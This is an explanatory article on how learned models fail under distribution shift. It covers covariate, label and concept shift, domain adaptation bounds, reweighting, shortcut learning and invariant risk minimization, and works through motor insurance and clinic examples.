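# How learned models fail when conditions change: distribution shift, new risks and the place of human judgement

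## What changes when a model leaves its training data

A learned model makes predictions using numerical settings derived from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses, and the language models behind chatbots are much larger examples. All of them rely on new cases resembling old ones in some respect. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can cause a model to fail even when the code is correct and nobody has changed the model since it last worked.

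Large models can also fail when conditions change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It gives the example of a model from before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, because that answer was correct until Messi changed clubs.

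Insurance is an unusually clear example of the problem, because an insurer must set a price before it knows what a policy will cost. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. The premium is the price the customer pays for cover. A claim is the customer's request for payment after a loss. Claim frequency is the number of claims per year of cover, so a policy in force for six months counts as half a year.

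### Fitting and testing

Take a motor insurer that wants to predict claim frequency. Its records hold one row per policy, with some inputs X (the driver's age, the car's age, how densely populated the driver's home district is) and an outcome Y, the number of claims. A model is a function f that turns X into a prediction of Y. To fit it, the insurer's analysts choose a loss function ℓ, which scores how bad a prediction is once the outcome is known, and a computer adjusts the settings of f to bring down the average loss over the n training rows:

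(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The insurer wants to minimise the risk itself, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the expected loss over the whole population the rows come from. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that nobody has data on the whole population, so practitioners minimise the empirical risk and hope that it approximates the risk.

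A model that fits its training data well can fail on new data even when nothing in the world has changed. A flexible model can reach a low training loss by memorising the training rows, including patterns that arose by chance. Analysts therefore hold back some rows, called the test set, and score the finished model on them.

Actuarial researchers often use a public set of French motor liability data, which *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) describes as 678,007 policies with their claims from one accounting year. *Tab-TRM* (2026) shows the usual set-up, in which claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of rare independent events. The mean is the time insured multiplied by a frequency that depends on the inputs. The baseline is a "null" model, which ignores every input and predicts the training average for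 everyone.

*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) reports losses for both kinds of model on the French data (lower is better). The null model had a loss of 25.213 on the training rows and 25.445 on the test rows. A neural network that used the inputs had losses of 23.777 and 23.849. The network's loss is hardly higher on the test rows, so it has not simply memorised the training rows. Its test loss is about 6% lower than the null model's. The gap is small partly because even a perfect estimate of a driver's claim frequency cannot predict whether that driver will crash this year.

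But both sets of rows come from the same portfolio in the same year, so the test measures how the model does on other policies of that kind. The score can serve as a forecast for next year only if we assume that past and future cases are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution P(X, Y). This assumption is usually abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues note in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume this, although probably any analysis of real-world data has to deal with some departure from it. Theorists have since derived bounds on the error that a given departure can add.

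*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin to insurers from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, suggests comparing a model's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after deployment. Only the second measurement can expose drift, a distribution shift that unfolds over time in a deployed model.

### One portfolio, two kinds of change

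A joint distribution splits into parts, and the standard vocabulary depends on which part moves:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y) is how common each outcome is. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input, and P(X|Y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with a given outcome.

Suppose an insurer covers two kinds of driver. Young drivers, who hold 20% of the policies, make 0.12 claims a year, and older drivers make 0.05. The average frequency is 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.064. The insurer has two models, each fitted on plenty of data. One uses age and predicts 0.12 for young drivers and 0.05 for older drivers. The other ignores age and predicts 0.064 for everybody. Both predict the right total number of claims for the portfolio.

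Now a rival stops selling to young drivers, who move to this insurer and make the mix 50/50. The average claim rate rises to 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.085. The model that uses age still predicts the right rate for each driver, and therefore the right total. The model that ignores age still predicts 0.064, so the actual rate is about a third higher than its forecast. If every claim costs the same, premiums based on that forecast cover only about three quarters of the cost of claims.

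In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) uses the term "sub-population shift" for the narrower case where only the proportions of known groups change. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues uses a smoking ban to show why covariate shift can be harmless. A ban changes how many people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a person whose own habits stay the same (Storkey sets passive smoking aside). A model with the correct P(Y|X) therefore does not need to be updated.

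That claim depends heavily on the model being correct. Another chapter of the same book shows that ordinary fitting goes wrong under covariate shift when a model is too simple to express the true relation. For example, a straight line might be fitted to claim frequency that falls with age and rises again among the very old. If most training rows belong to people between thirty and sixty, the line will fit them well but misprice eighty-year-olds. This costs the insurer little until many eighty-year-olds buy policies.

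The model also has to include the inputs that matter. Storkey observes that a change in an unrecorded variable can alter the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome. If an insurer's customers shift towards riskier ages, this is a covariate shift for a model that includes age, because the mix of ages changes but the risk at each age stays the same. For a model that includes only the colour of the car, the relation itself changes, because the risk rises for every colour at once.

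The second kind of change is concept shift, in which P(Y|X) itself changes. The mix stays at 20% young drivers and 80% others, but young drivers' frequency rises to 0.15, perhaps because phones have become more distracting. The average becomes 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.070.

| Situation | Young drivers' share | True frequency, young / older | True average | Average predicted using age | Average predicted ignoring age |
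|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Concept shift | 20% | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The average has moved much less than it did under the new mix, but now the better model is wrong too. Claims from young drivers are 25% above its forecast. Nobody could detect this change from the incoming applications, because the mix of ages is the same as before. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example with a classifier of cats and dogs. If all the labels swapped overnight while the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

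Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the hardest of the standard types. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this is because the change originates outside the learning procedure, and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. In practice, the problem is manageable because most such changes are gradual.

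### When the outcome comes first

In motor insurance, inputs such as a driver's inexperience help cause the outcome, a crash. In medicine, the outcome often causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) addresses this second case. When a disease spreads, more people have it, but it still causes the same symptoms. This pattern, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, is called label shift.

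Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. Among 1,000 patients, 9 infected and 99 uninfected people have a fever, so a feverish patient has about an 8% chance of being infected. If an epidemic raises the infected share to 10%, 90 infected and 90 uninfected people have a fever, and the chance rises to 50%, but a model fitted before the epidemic would still estimate about 8%.

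So P(Y|X) also changes under label shift, even though the disease behaves exactly as before. Unlike with concept shift, anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the new probabilities from the old ones.

Neither version of the motor example is a label shift, although claims became more common in both. As a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* sets out, P(Y) can also change under covariate shift, because the new mix contains more risky cases. An insurer that watches only its total claims cannot tell whether it has acquired different customers or its old customers have become worse drivers. If the customers are different, the cruder model needs age as an input. If the old customers are driving worse, both models need new claims data.

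Real changes often don't fit one category. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, partly because they thought such cases were rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve at the time. It seems doubtful that they are rarer, at least in insurance. If young drivers' claims rise, the insurer raises their premiums and some of them leave, so the mix of insured drivers changes too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports similar criticism of covariate and label shift, which remain the most popular assumptions partly because they are convenient to compute with.

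The terminology is also inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found distribution shift under half a dozen names, such as "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including two in a single paper. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and concept shift is also called "concept drift".

Some shifts are present from the start because the training cases were a biased selection, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues name as a main cause of shift alongside changing environments. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup its writers once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels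 or diet, none of which would have helped with real patients. Lenders face a similar problem continually, because applicants whom the old model rejected never get the chance to repay or default, and so never enter the data for the next model.

### Risks with no past cases

Covariate, label and concept shift are each defined by comparing data from before and after a change. A novel risk is a source of loss that is absent or almost absent from the training data, so there is little or no earlier data for such a comparison.

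Suppose the motor insurer starts to cover cars whose manufacturer updates their software remotely, and one day a faulty update disables the brakes on thousands of them. The insurer's past data contains no such cars and no such event. Its model will still return 0.12 or 0.05 for each of these policies, depending on the driver's age, with no indication that the number is a guess. Independence, the other half of the i.i.d. assumption, also fails because these claims share one cause.

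A common correction for covariate shift weights each training row by how probable such a case is now, divided by how probable it was in training. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that this requires every case that can occur in use to have had some chance of occurring in training. If that chance was zero, the weight would have to be infinite, and the training data would contain no row to apply it to.

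Concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), has the same problem. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that existing measures of it are ill-defined when the old and new inputs do not overlap. The paper proposes pairing new cases with old ones in the way that moves one distribution onto the other over the least total distance, then comparing outcomes within the pairs. This measure is well defined, but it compares remotely updated cars with whichever ordinary cars lie nearest in the data. Estimating it still requires outcomes for the new cars, which an insurer writing its first such policy does not have.

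The boundary between a concept shift and a novel risk is not perfectly sharp. If the cars had been in the portfolio for years and only the faulty update was new, one could call the event a concept shift, since familiar inputs now lead to different outcomes. In practice, the distinction affects what the insurer can do next. When young drivers' claim frequency rises gradually from 0.12 to 0.15, claims come in month by month and the insurer can refit its model. With a novel risk, the first informative data point may be the disaster itself, and the insurer has to set a price or decline the business before it happens.

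The two-age portfolio is easy to reason about because its true frequencies are known by construction. A working insurer has only last year's claims and a model that passed its test. Why do models with good test scores go wrong, and could training them differently have prevented it? How much of a change can anyone detect before the claims come in, when a concept shift may leave every application looking normal? If young drivers' claims rise, the cause matters because phones, faster cars and a new habit of reporting small scratches would each continue, spread or fade differently. How much of that causal knowledge does a reliable prediction need, and do current models have it? Where the records contain nothing relevant, an experienced underwriter may still have a view. When is that view better than the model's prediction?

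## Why a good test score does not carry over to new conditions

A model's risk, or expected loss, depends on where its cases come from. Let P be the distribution that produced the training data and Q the distribution the model meets in use. The risks of a model f under the two are

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The test set estimates R_P, but the insurer's results next year depend on R_Q. The loss of accuracy is R_Q(f) − R_P(f). A larger test set does not reduce this loss, because more rows from P only make the estimate of R_P more precise.

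### Splitting the loss of accuracy

Write r_P(x) for the model's expected loss on cases with input x under the old relation P(Y|X), and r_Q(x) for its expected loss on such cases under the new relation. The loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = { E_Q[r_P(X)] − E_P[r_P(X)] } + E_Q[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)]

The part in curly brackets changes only the mix of inputs and keeps the old relation, while the remaining part changes only the relation and keeps the new mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split and looks for the subgroups that are most affected. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points to an older form of the idea, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which econometricians use to explain disparities between groups.

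Suppose a model predicts whether an insurance claim will end in court, and it is wrong for 10% of property claims and 30% of injury claims. If 80% of claims concern property and the rest concern injury, its overall error rate is 14%. Then the mix shifts to half property and half injury, and a new law raises the error rate on injury claims to 40%, so the overall error rate rises to 25%. An analyst who applies the new mix first would attribute 6 of the 11 extra points to the mix and 5 to the law, but one who applies the law first would attribute 9 to the mix and 2 to the law. The split is therefore partly a matter of convention.

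The formula has a more serious problem when the old and new inputs do not overlap, because r_P(x) is undefined for an input that never occurs under P. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the two relations on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both P and Q. It separates three sources of loss: a changed relation on these shared inputs, difficult but familiar cases becoming more common, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

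They tried this on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job:

| Training data and use | Main source of the loss | Accuracy in use | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without data on education; used in Maryland | Changed relation | 61% | Add education as an input | 70% |
| Only people aged up to 25; used for all ages | Inputs absent from training | 66% | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
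| Too many people aged up to 25; used for all ages | Changed mix of familiar inputs | 69% | Reweight the existing data | 80% |

The researchers created these shifts themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis. Real shifts are probably harder to diagnose. Still, the results show why the split is useful, since collecting new data costs much more than reweighting old data.

In the Maryland case, an unrecorded variable alters the relation, as Storkey described. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such shifts are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders (a confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other). Insurers' policy records are tabular data of this kind.

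All of these diagnoses require some outcomes from the new conditions, but an insurer often has to decide whether to trust a model before seeing any.

### A bound on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a model's error under new conditions. Their result covers yes/no predictions, where the risk is simply the chance of being wrong. Let H be the set of models under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. For every model h in H,

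R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

R_P(h) is the error under the old conditions, which a test set can estimate.

The divergence d(P, Q) compares only the inputs. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. This measure is sensible because if two models almost always agree on old cases but often disagree on new ones, the old data give little basis for choosing between them.

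Estimating the divergence d requires no outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues label each old input 0 and each new input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimated divergence. (The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records grows.) But this estimate is a lower bound on d, and the theorem requires an upper bound. If the classifier cannot separate old inputs from new ones, that suggests d is small but does not prove it.

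The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any one model in H can reach on both distributions together:

λ = min over h in H of [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]

Call the model that reaches this minimum h\*. The proof of the bound takes three steps:

1. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. So R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement under P.
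3. Under P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h\*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*) is λ.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new conditions, because it includes the error of h\* on new outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt an old model. The classifier of cats and dogs whose labels swap overnight is the extreme case. The pictures are the same as before, so d is 0. A model that was always right before the swap is always wrong after it, so R_P = 0 and R_Q = 1. Any model's errors before and after the swap add up to 1, so λ is also 1 and accounts for the entire failure.

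*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a cross-domain error, which measures how badly the correct labelling rule for one set of conditions performs under the other. Calculating this error still requires knowing the outcomes under the new conditions.

Ben-David and colleagues examined the bound with Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether a review was positive. They trained on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and tested on clothing. They judged λ to be negligible, since words of praise are much the same for every product. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than a coin toss. But training on more distant products did lead to more errors on clothing, so the theory helped to rank sources of data even though it could not forecast the error itself.

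Transforming the inputs until old and new ones look alike lowers d in the bound, but it can raise λ. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which matched inputs and a low error on old data do not produce a low error on new data. Cai and colleagues found that, on satellite images, a method that matches inputs in this way reduced the loss due to changed inputs but increased the loss due to a changed relation, and overall did no better than ordinary training.

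### Reweighting old records

If P(Y|X) has stayed the same, it is possible to estimate R_Q from old outcomes. Under this assumption of covariate shift, r_P and r_Q are one function r. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs under P and Q. Then

R_Q(f) = ∫ r(x) q(x) dx = ∫ r(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx = E_P[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

This justifies the correction mentioned earlier, called importance weighting, which multiplies each old record's loss by w(x) and then averages as usual. The middle step divides by p(x), so the old data must cover the new.

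In practice, the weights are unknown, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes how analysts estimate them from samples of old and new inputs. One way is to reuse a classifier that separates old from new. If old and new inputs are mixed in equal proportions and the classifier gives a record a probability c of being new, that record's weight is c/(1 − c). Errors in these estimates add to the uncertainty, and theory only partly accounts for them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly.

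Even perfect weights have a cost. Suppose young drivers account for 1% of an insurer's 10,000 training records and 50% of its new business. Each of the 100 young drivers' records gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.50/0.99 ≈ 0.505. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 252,525. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 252,525 ≈ 396

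So the weighted records are about as informative as 396 records from the new business. The margin of error is about five times as wide as it would be with 10,000 such records. At 0.12 claims per driver per year, the 100 young drivers would make about 12 claims in a year, and the estimate for half of the new portfolio would depend on those 12.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, link this quantity to a guaranteed limit on the reweighted model's error. The limit rises in proportion to one over the square root of the effective share of the records, which is about 4% here. They also prove that adding inputs never increases the effective share in the underlying population. If a second, independent input had shifted by the same amount, the effective share would be only 4% of 4%, or about 16 records.

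Adding inputs makes covariate shift more plausible, as education did in Maryland, but leaves fewer old records that resemble the new cases. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting or combining inputs before reweighting. This keeps more of the old records usable, but discarding the wrong input may bring back the changed relation between inputs and outcome.

A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the example, a power of ½ increases the effective sample size from 396 to about 5,995. However, young drivers then have only 9% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimate varies less but reflects the wrong mix of drivers. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) shows that the best power can lie between 0 and 1, and averages models fitted with several powers instead of choosing one. When the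 model is flexible enough to express the true relation, the method moves towards no weighting. This fits Storkey's point that a correct model does not need an update under covariate shift.

### When outcomes become more or less common

Label shift requires different weights. The distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, so the weight depends only on the outcome. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) gives this weight as v(y) = Q(y)/P(y), but Q(y) is unknown because nobody has yet observed the new outcomes.

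Lipton and colleagues' method recovers Q(y) from the model's own predictions. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a model predicts each outcome for cases with each true outcome. Let C(i, j) be the share of cases with true outcome j for which the model predicts i. Analysts can measure C on old labelled data. Under label shift it stays the same, because the model receives the same kinds of input for each outcome as before. So the share of new cases for which the model predicts i is

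Q(prediction = i) = Σⱼ C(i, j) · Q(Y = j)

The left side only requires counting predictions, so the analyst can solve these equations for Q(Y = j).

At the clinic, 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever, so fever is a crude prediction of infection. The infected share used to be 1%, but 18% of patients now have a fever, and the clinic can use that figure to update the prediction without any new diagnoses. If q is the new infected share, then 0.18 = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = 10%. Dividing each group's new share by its old share gives weights of 0.10/0.01 = 10 for infected patients and 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 for uninfected patients. Before the change, the odds that a feverish patient was infected were 1 to 11. Multiplying them by 10/0.91 ≈ 11 gives even odds, or a 50% chance of infection.

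The method works only if the predictions differ enough between outcomes. In the clinic, the calculation divides by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an error of one percentage point in the share with a fever becomes an error of 1.25 points in q. If 50% of infected and 45% of uninfected patients had a fever, it would divide by 0.05, and the same error would become 20 points. A finite table is not enough for continuous outcomes, such as the cost of a claim, and *Learning under Target Shift* describes estimating weights in that case as comparatively underexplored.

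The correction also depends entirely on label shift being the right assumption. A rise in fevers from 10.8% to 18% has other possible explanations:

| Why more patients have a fever | What stays the same | Infected per 1,000 patients | Chance that a feverish patient is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection has spread | How often infected and uninfected people have a fever (label shift) | 100 | 50% |
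| Another clinic now refers its feverish patients here | The chance of infection with and without a fever (covariate shift) | About 16 | About 8% |
| A different illness is causing fevers among the uninfected | The number of infected patients | 10 | 5% |

The clinic's old records and its new count of fevers are the same in all three cases, yet the right answer ranges from 5% to 50%. No algorithm can tell from this data which case applies, but a doctor who knows that the other clinic has started to refer patients can tell easily.

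### What is impossible without assumptions

The clinic's difficulty is general. As Zhang and colleagues note, if Q may differ from P arbitrarily, old records and new inputs are not enough to determine the best predictions for Q. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions would make them enough, considering similar inputs (a small d), one model that does well under both conditions (a small λ), and covariate shift.

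Covariate shift is a surprisingly weak assumption. It is not enough when combined with only a small d or only a small λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that, under either pair of assumptions, any method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time on some problems, however many old records and new inputs it uses. A small d and a small λ together are enough without covariate shift, as the earlier bound implies.

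The survey gives an example with points along a line. The old cases are at odd positions and all have outcome 0, while the new cases are at even positions and all have outcome 1. The models are cut-offs that predict 1 below some position and 0 above it. With many closely spaced points, d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because the two sets share no position at which the relation between position and outcome could differ. But a model that fits the old cases perfectly is wrong about nearly all of the new ones. Although the example is contrived, it shows a real limit of covariate shift, which constrains the relation only at inputs that both distributions contain. It therefore cannot help with a car or a building of a kind the insurer has never covered.

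This example cannot arise if the old data cover the new cases, and reweighting can then be very effective. Suppose old cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the old cases is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of cases above 0.9. If all new cases are above 0.9, this model is wrong every time. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and removes every error on the new cases. But Ben David and colleagues prove that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even though the two tasks look identical in the available data.

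Coverage can also require a very large amount of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of records needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be new records without outcomes, which are usually easy to collect.

Another example in the survey shows why such records help. Suppose three cases lie in a row, with outcomes 1, 0 and 1, and a model can only divide the row with a single cut. No cut gets all three right. If the new business contains only the left and middle cases, one cut gets both right, and if it contains only the middle and right cases, a different cut does. Looking at the new applications can show which cut to use, whereas more old outcomes cannot.

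Unlabelled records can show how the inputs are distributed under new conditions, but they cannot confirm that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) observes that most assumptions in domain adaptation are untestable in practice, and that few researchers try to test them even in controlled settings where they could. In applied work, people therefore usually have to justify an assumption using knowledge of how the data arose, including its causes.

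Labelled cases from the new conditions reduce the dependence on assumptions, and a few thousand can be enough to make the old data unnecessary. Ben-David and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error from training on a weighted combination of old and new labelled cases. With values similar to those in their review experiment (a linear model with 1,600 word counts as inputs, and a total divergence of 0.715 between old and new conditions), the bound is lowest when the old data gets no weight once there are about 3,130 new labelled cases, even if the supply of old data is unlimited. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the divergence, so doubling the divergence cuts it to a quarter. These figures are rough guides because they come from minimising an upper bound. A large motor insurer could collect a few thousand new policy outcomes within a year, but even one new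 outcome for a rare catastrophe may take decades.

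## Why models learn relations that do not last, and training methods meant to prevent it

How much accuracy a model loses under new conditions depends partly on which patterns it uses. Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training data, so it favours any pattern that helps to predict outcomes in those data. An input can receive a large weight because it causes the outcome, because it results from the outcome, or because the two happened to occur together during the period the data cover.

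Suppose a motor insurer trains a model to detect fraud. Half of its training claims are fraudulent, and the claims are split equally between two regions, North and South. One input records whether the driver's account contradicts the damage to the car, which is true of 75% of fraudulent claims and 25% of honest ones in every region. Another records whether an independent garage did the repair. A fraud ring works with such garages, so they handle 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones in the North, and 80% and 20% in the South. Apart from their links to fraud, the two inputs are unrelated.

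In the pooled data, a contradiction multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an independent garage multiplies them by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7. When the two inputs conflict, the garage outweighs the contradiction, so the most accurate rule uses only the garage. This rule is right for 85% of both the training claims and the test claims, because they come from the same regions. The insurer then expands into a region where the ring uses the insurer's own approved garages. There, independent garages handle 10% of fraudulent claims and 90% of honest ones.

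| Flag a claim as fraud if | Correct in the North | Correct in the South | Correct in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account contradicts the damage | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| An independent garage did the repair | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The garage is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this formally. It divides the inputs into core features, whose distribution for each outcome is the same in training and in use, and spurious features, whose distribution for each outcome changes. By this definition, nobody can identify a spurious feature from a single set of training data, because that requires knowing how the feature is distributed in use.

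Researchers have found shortcuts in many kinds of data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the texture or background of an image, rare words in a text, and clinicians' rules of thumb in medical records. A model that relies on such shortcuts can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on some groups of people.

### Shortcuts in easy tasks

In the fraud example, the lasting pattern is weaker than the shortcut, but models also take shortcuts when the lasting pattern would be enough on its own. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small neural networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. On plain images, the networks could reach about 95% accuracy. Monin then gave each training image a corner pixel whose colour revealed the answer,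 and tested the networks on images without that pixel.

In many runs, accuracy on the two kinds of image was similar for a long time. Then a large and lasting gap opened, with accuracy high when the pixel was present and much lower when it was absent. Runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as a network's starting values, could behave very differently. In the main batch, 84 runs never showed a lasting gap. This is a toy task with tiny networks, but it shows that a network can come to depend on a shortcut late in training, without its accuracy on training images showing any sign of a problem.

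Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why this happens even in easy tasks. They studied simple classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's settings in small steps that each reduce the loss. They found two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew:

- Gradient descent favours classifiers that separate the outcomes by a wide margin with small weights. If the shortcut works for most rows, using it lets the classifier separate those rows with smaller weights, so the final model keeps some reliance on it.
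- Each step averages over all the rows, and most of them reward the shortcut. The model therefore gives it weight early on, and this weight can take extremely long to fade even if the final solution does not need it.

### Models that tie on the test set

Sometimes the training data do not favour the wrong pattern but simply cannot distinguish it from the right one. Suppose that every car under three years old in a portfolio has automatic emergency braking, and no older car has it. The newer cars make 0.04 claims a year and the older ones 0.05. An insurer fits the model

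frequency = 0.05 − a · (car is new) − b · (car has automatic braking)

Any a and b that add up to 0.01 fit the training and test rows equally well. A few years later, some cars are no longer new but still have automatic braking. The model predicts 0.05 − b for these cars, which could be anything from 0.04 to 0.05 if neither a nor b is negative. The price of the policy may then depend on the values of a and b that the computer happened to start with.

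Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Underspecification occurs when many models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, but behave differently under new conditions. To detect it, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, that left the ordinary test score intact. They then ran stress tests, which measure a model's behaviour on a point that matters in practice.

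They did this with production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from electronic health records. In all four areas, versions of the same system that scored equally on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests, and the ordinary test score gave no way to tell which would cope better. This spread is the important result because the models would all have become worse together if the new conditions had broken a relation they all relied on.

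Correcting underspecification usually loses less accuracy than correcting a shortcut that the data favour. An insurer that stops using the garage as a sign of fraud loses 10 points of accuracy in the North and South. In the braking example, it can choose any split between a and b without losing accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that requiring sensible behaviour need not lower the test score. But someone has to know which behaviour is sensible. In this example, that depends on how many crashes automatic braking prevents, which the insurer cannot learn from its records.

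### Three changes to the training objective

Researchers have tried to build this kind of knowledge into training. In domain generalization, a model is trained on labelled data from several sources, called domains or environments, and then has to predict in a domain that contributed no training data. Each of the insurer's regions is a domain.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. It divides a model into a part Φ that turns the inputs into features and a part w that predicts the outcome from those features. Let R_e be the risk in environment e. IRM minimises

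Σₑ R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every environment e separately

The constraint rules out features whose relation to the outcome varies between environments. In the fraud example, a claim with a contradictory account has a 75% chance of being fraudulent in both regions, so one predictor is best for both. A claim from an independent garage has a 90% chance in the North and an 80% chance in the South. No single prediction is best in both regions, so IRM discards the garage. (The constraint is hard to compute, so in practice IRM adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in some environment.)

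IRM can only discard a shortcut whose link to the answer varies within the training data. If the figure were 90% in both regions, the garage would satisfy the constraint as well as the contradiction does. In practice, some variation may still not be enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments with coloured digits, where the colour usually indicates the right answer in some domains and the wrong one in another. The standard methods were accurate where colour helped but performed poorly in the domain where it misled. Adding a training domain with a weaker link in the usual direction did not solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed link removed most of the difference in accuracy.

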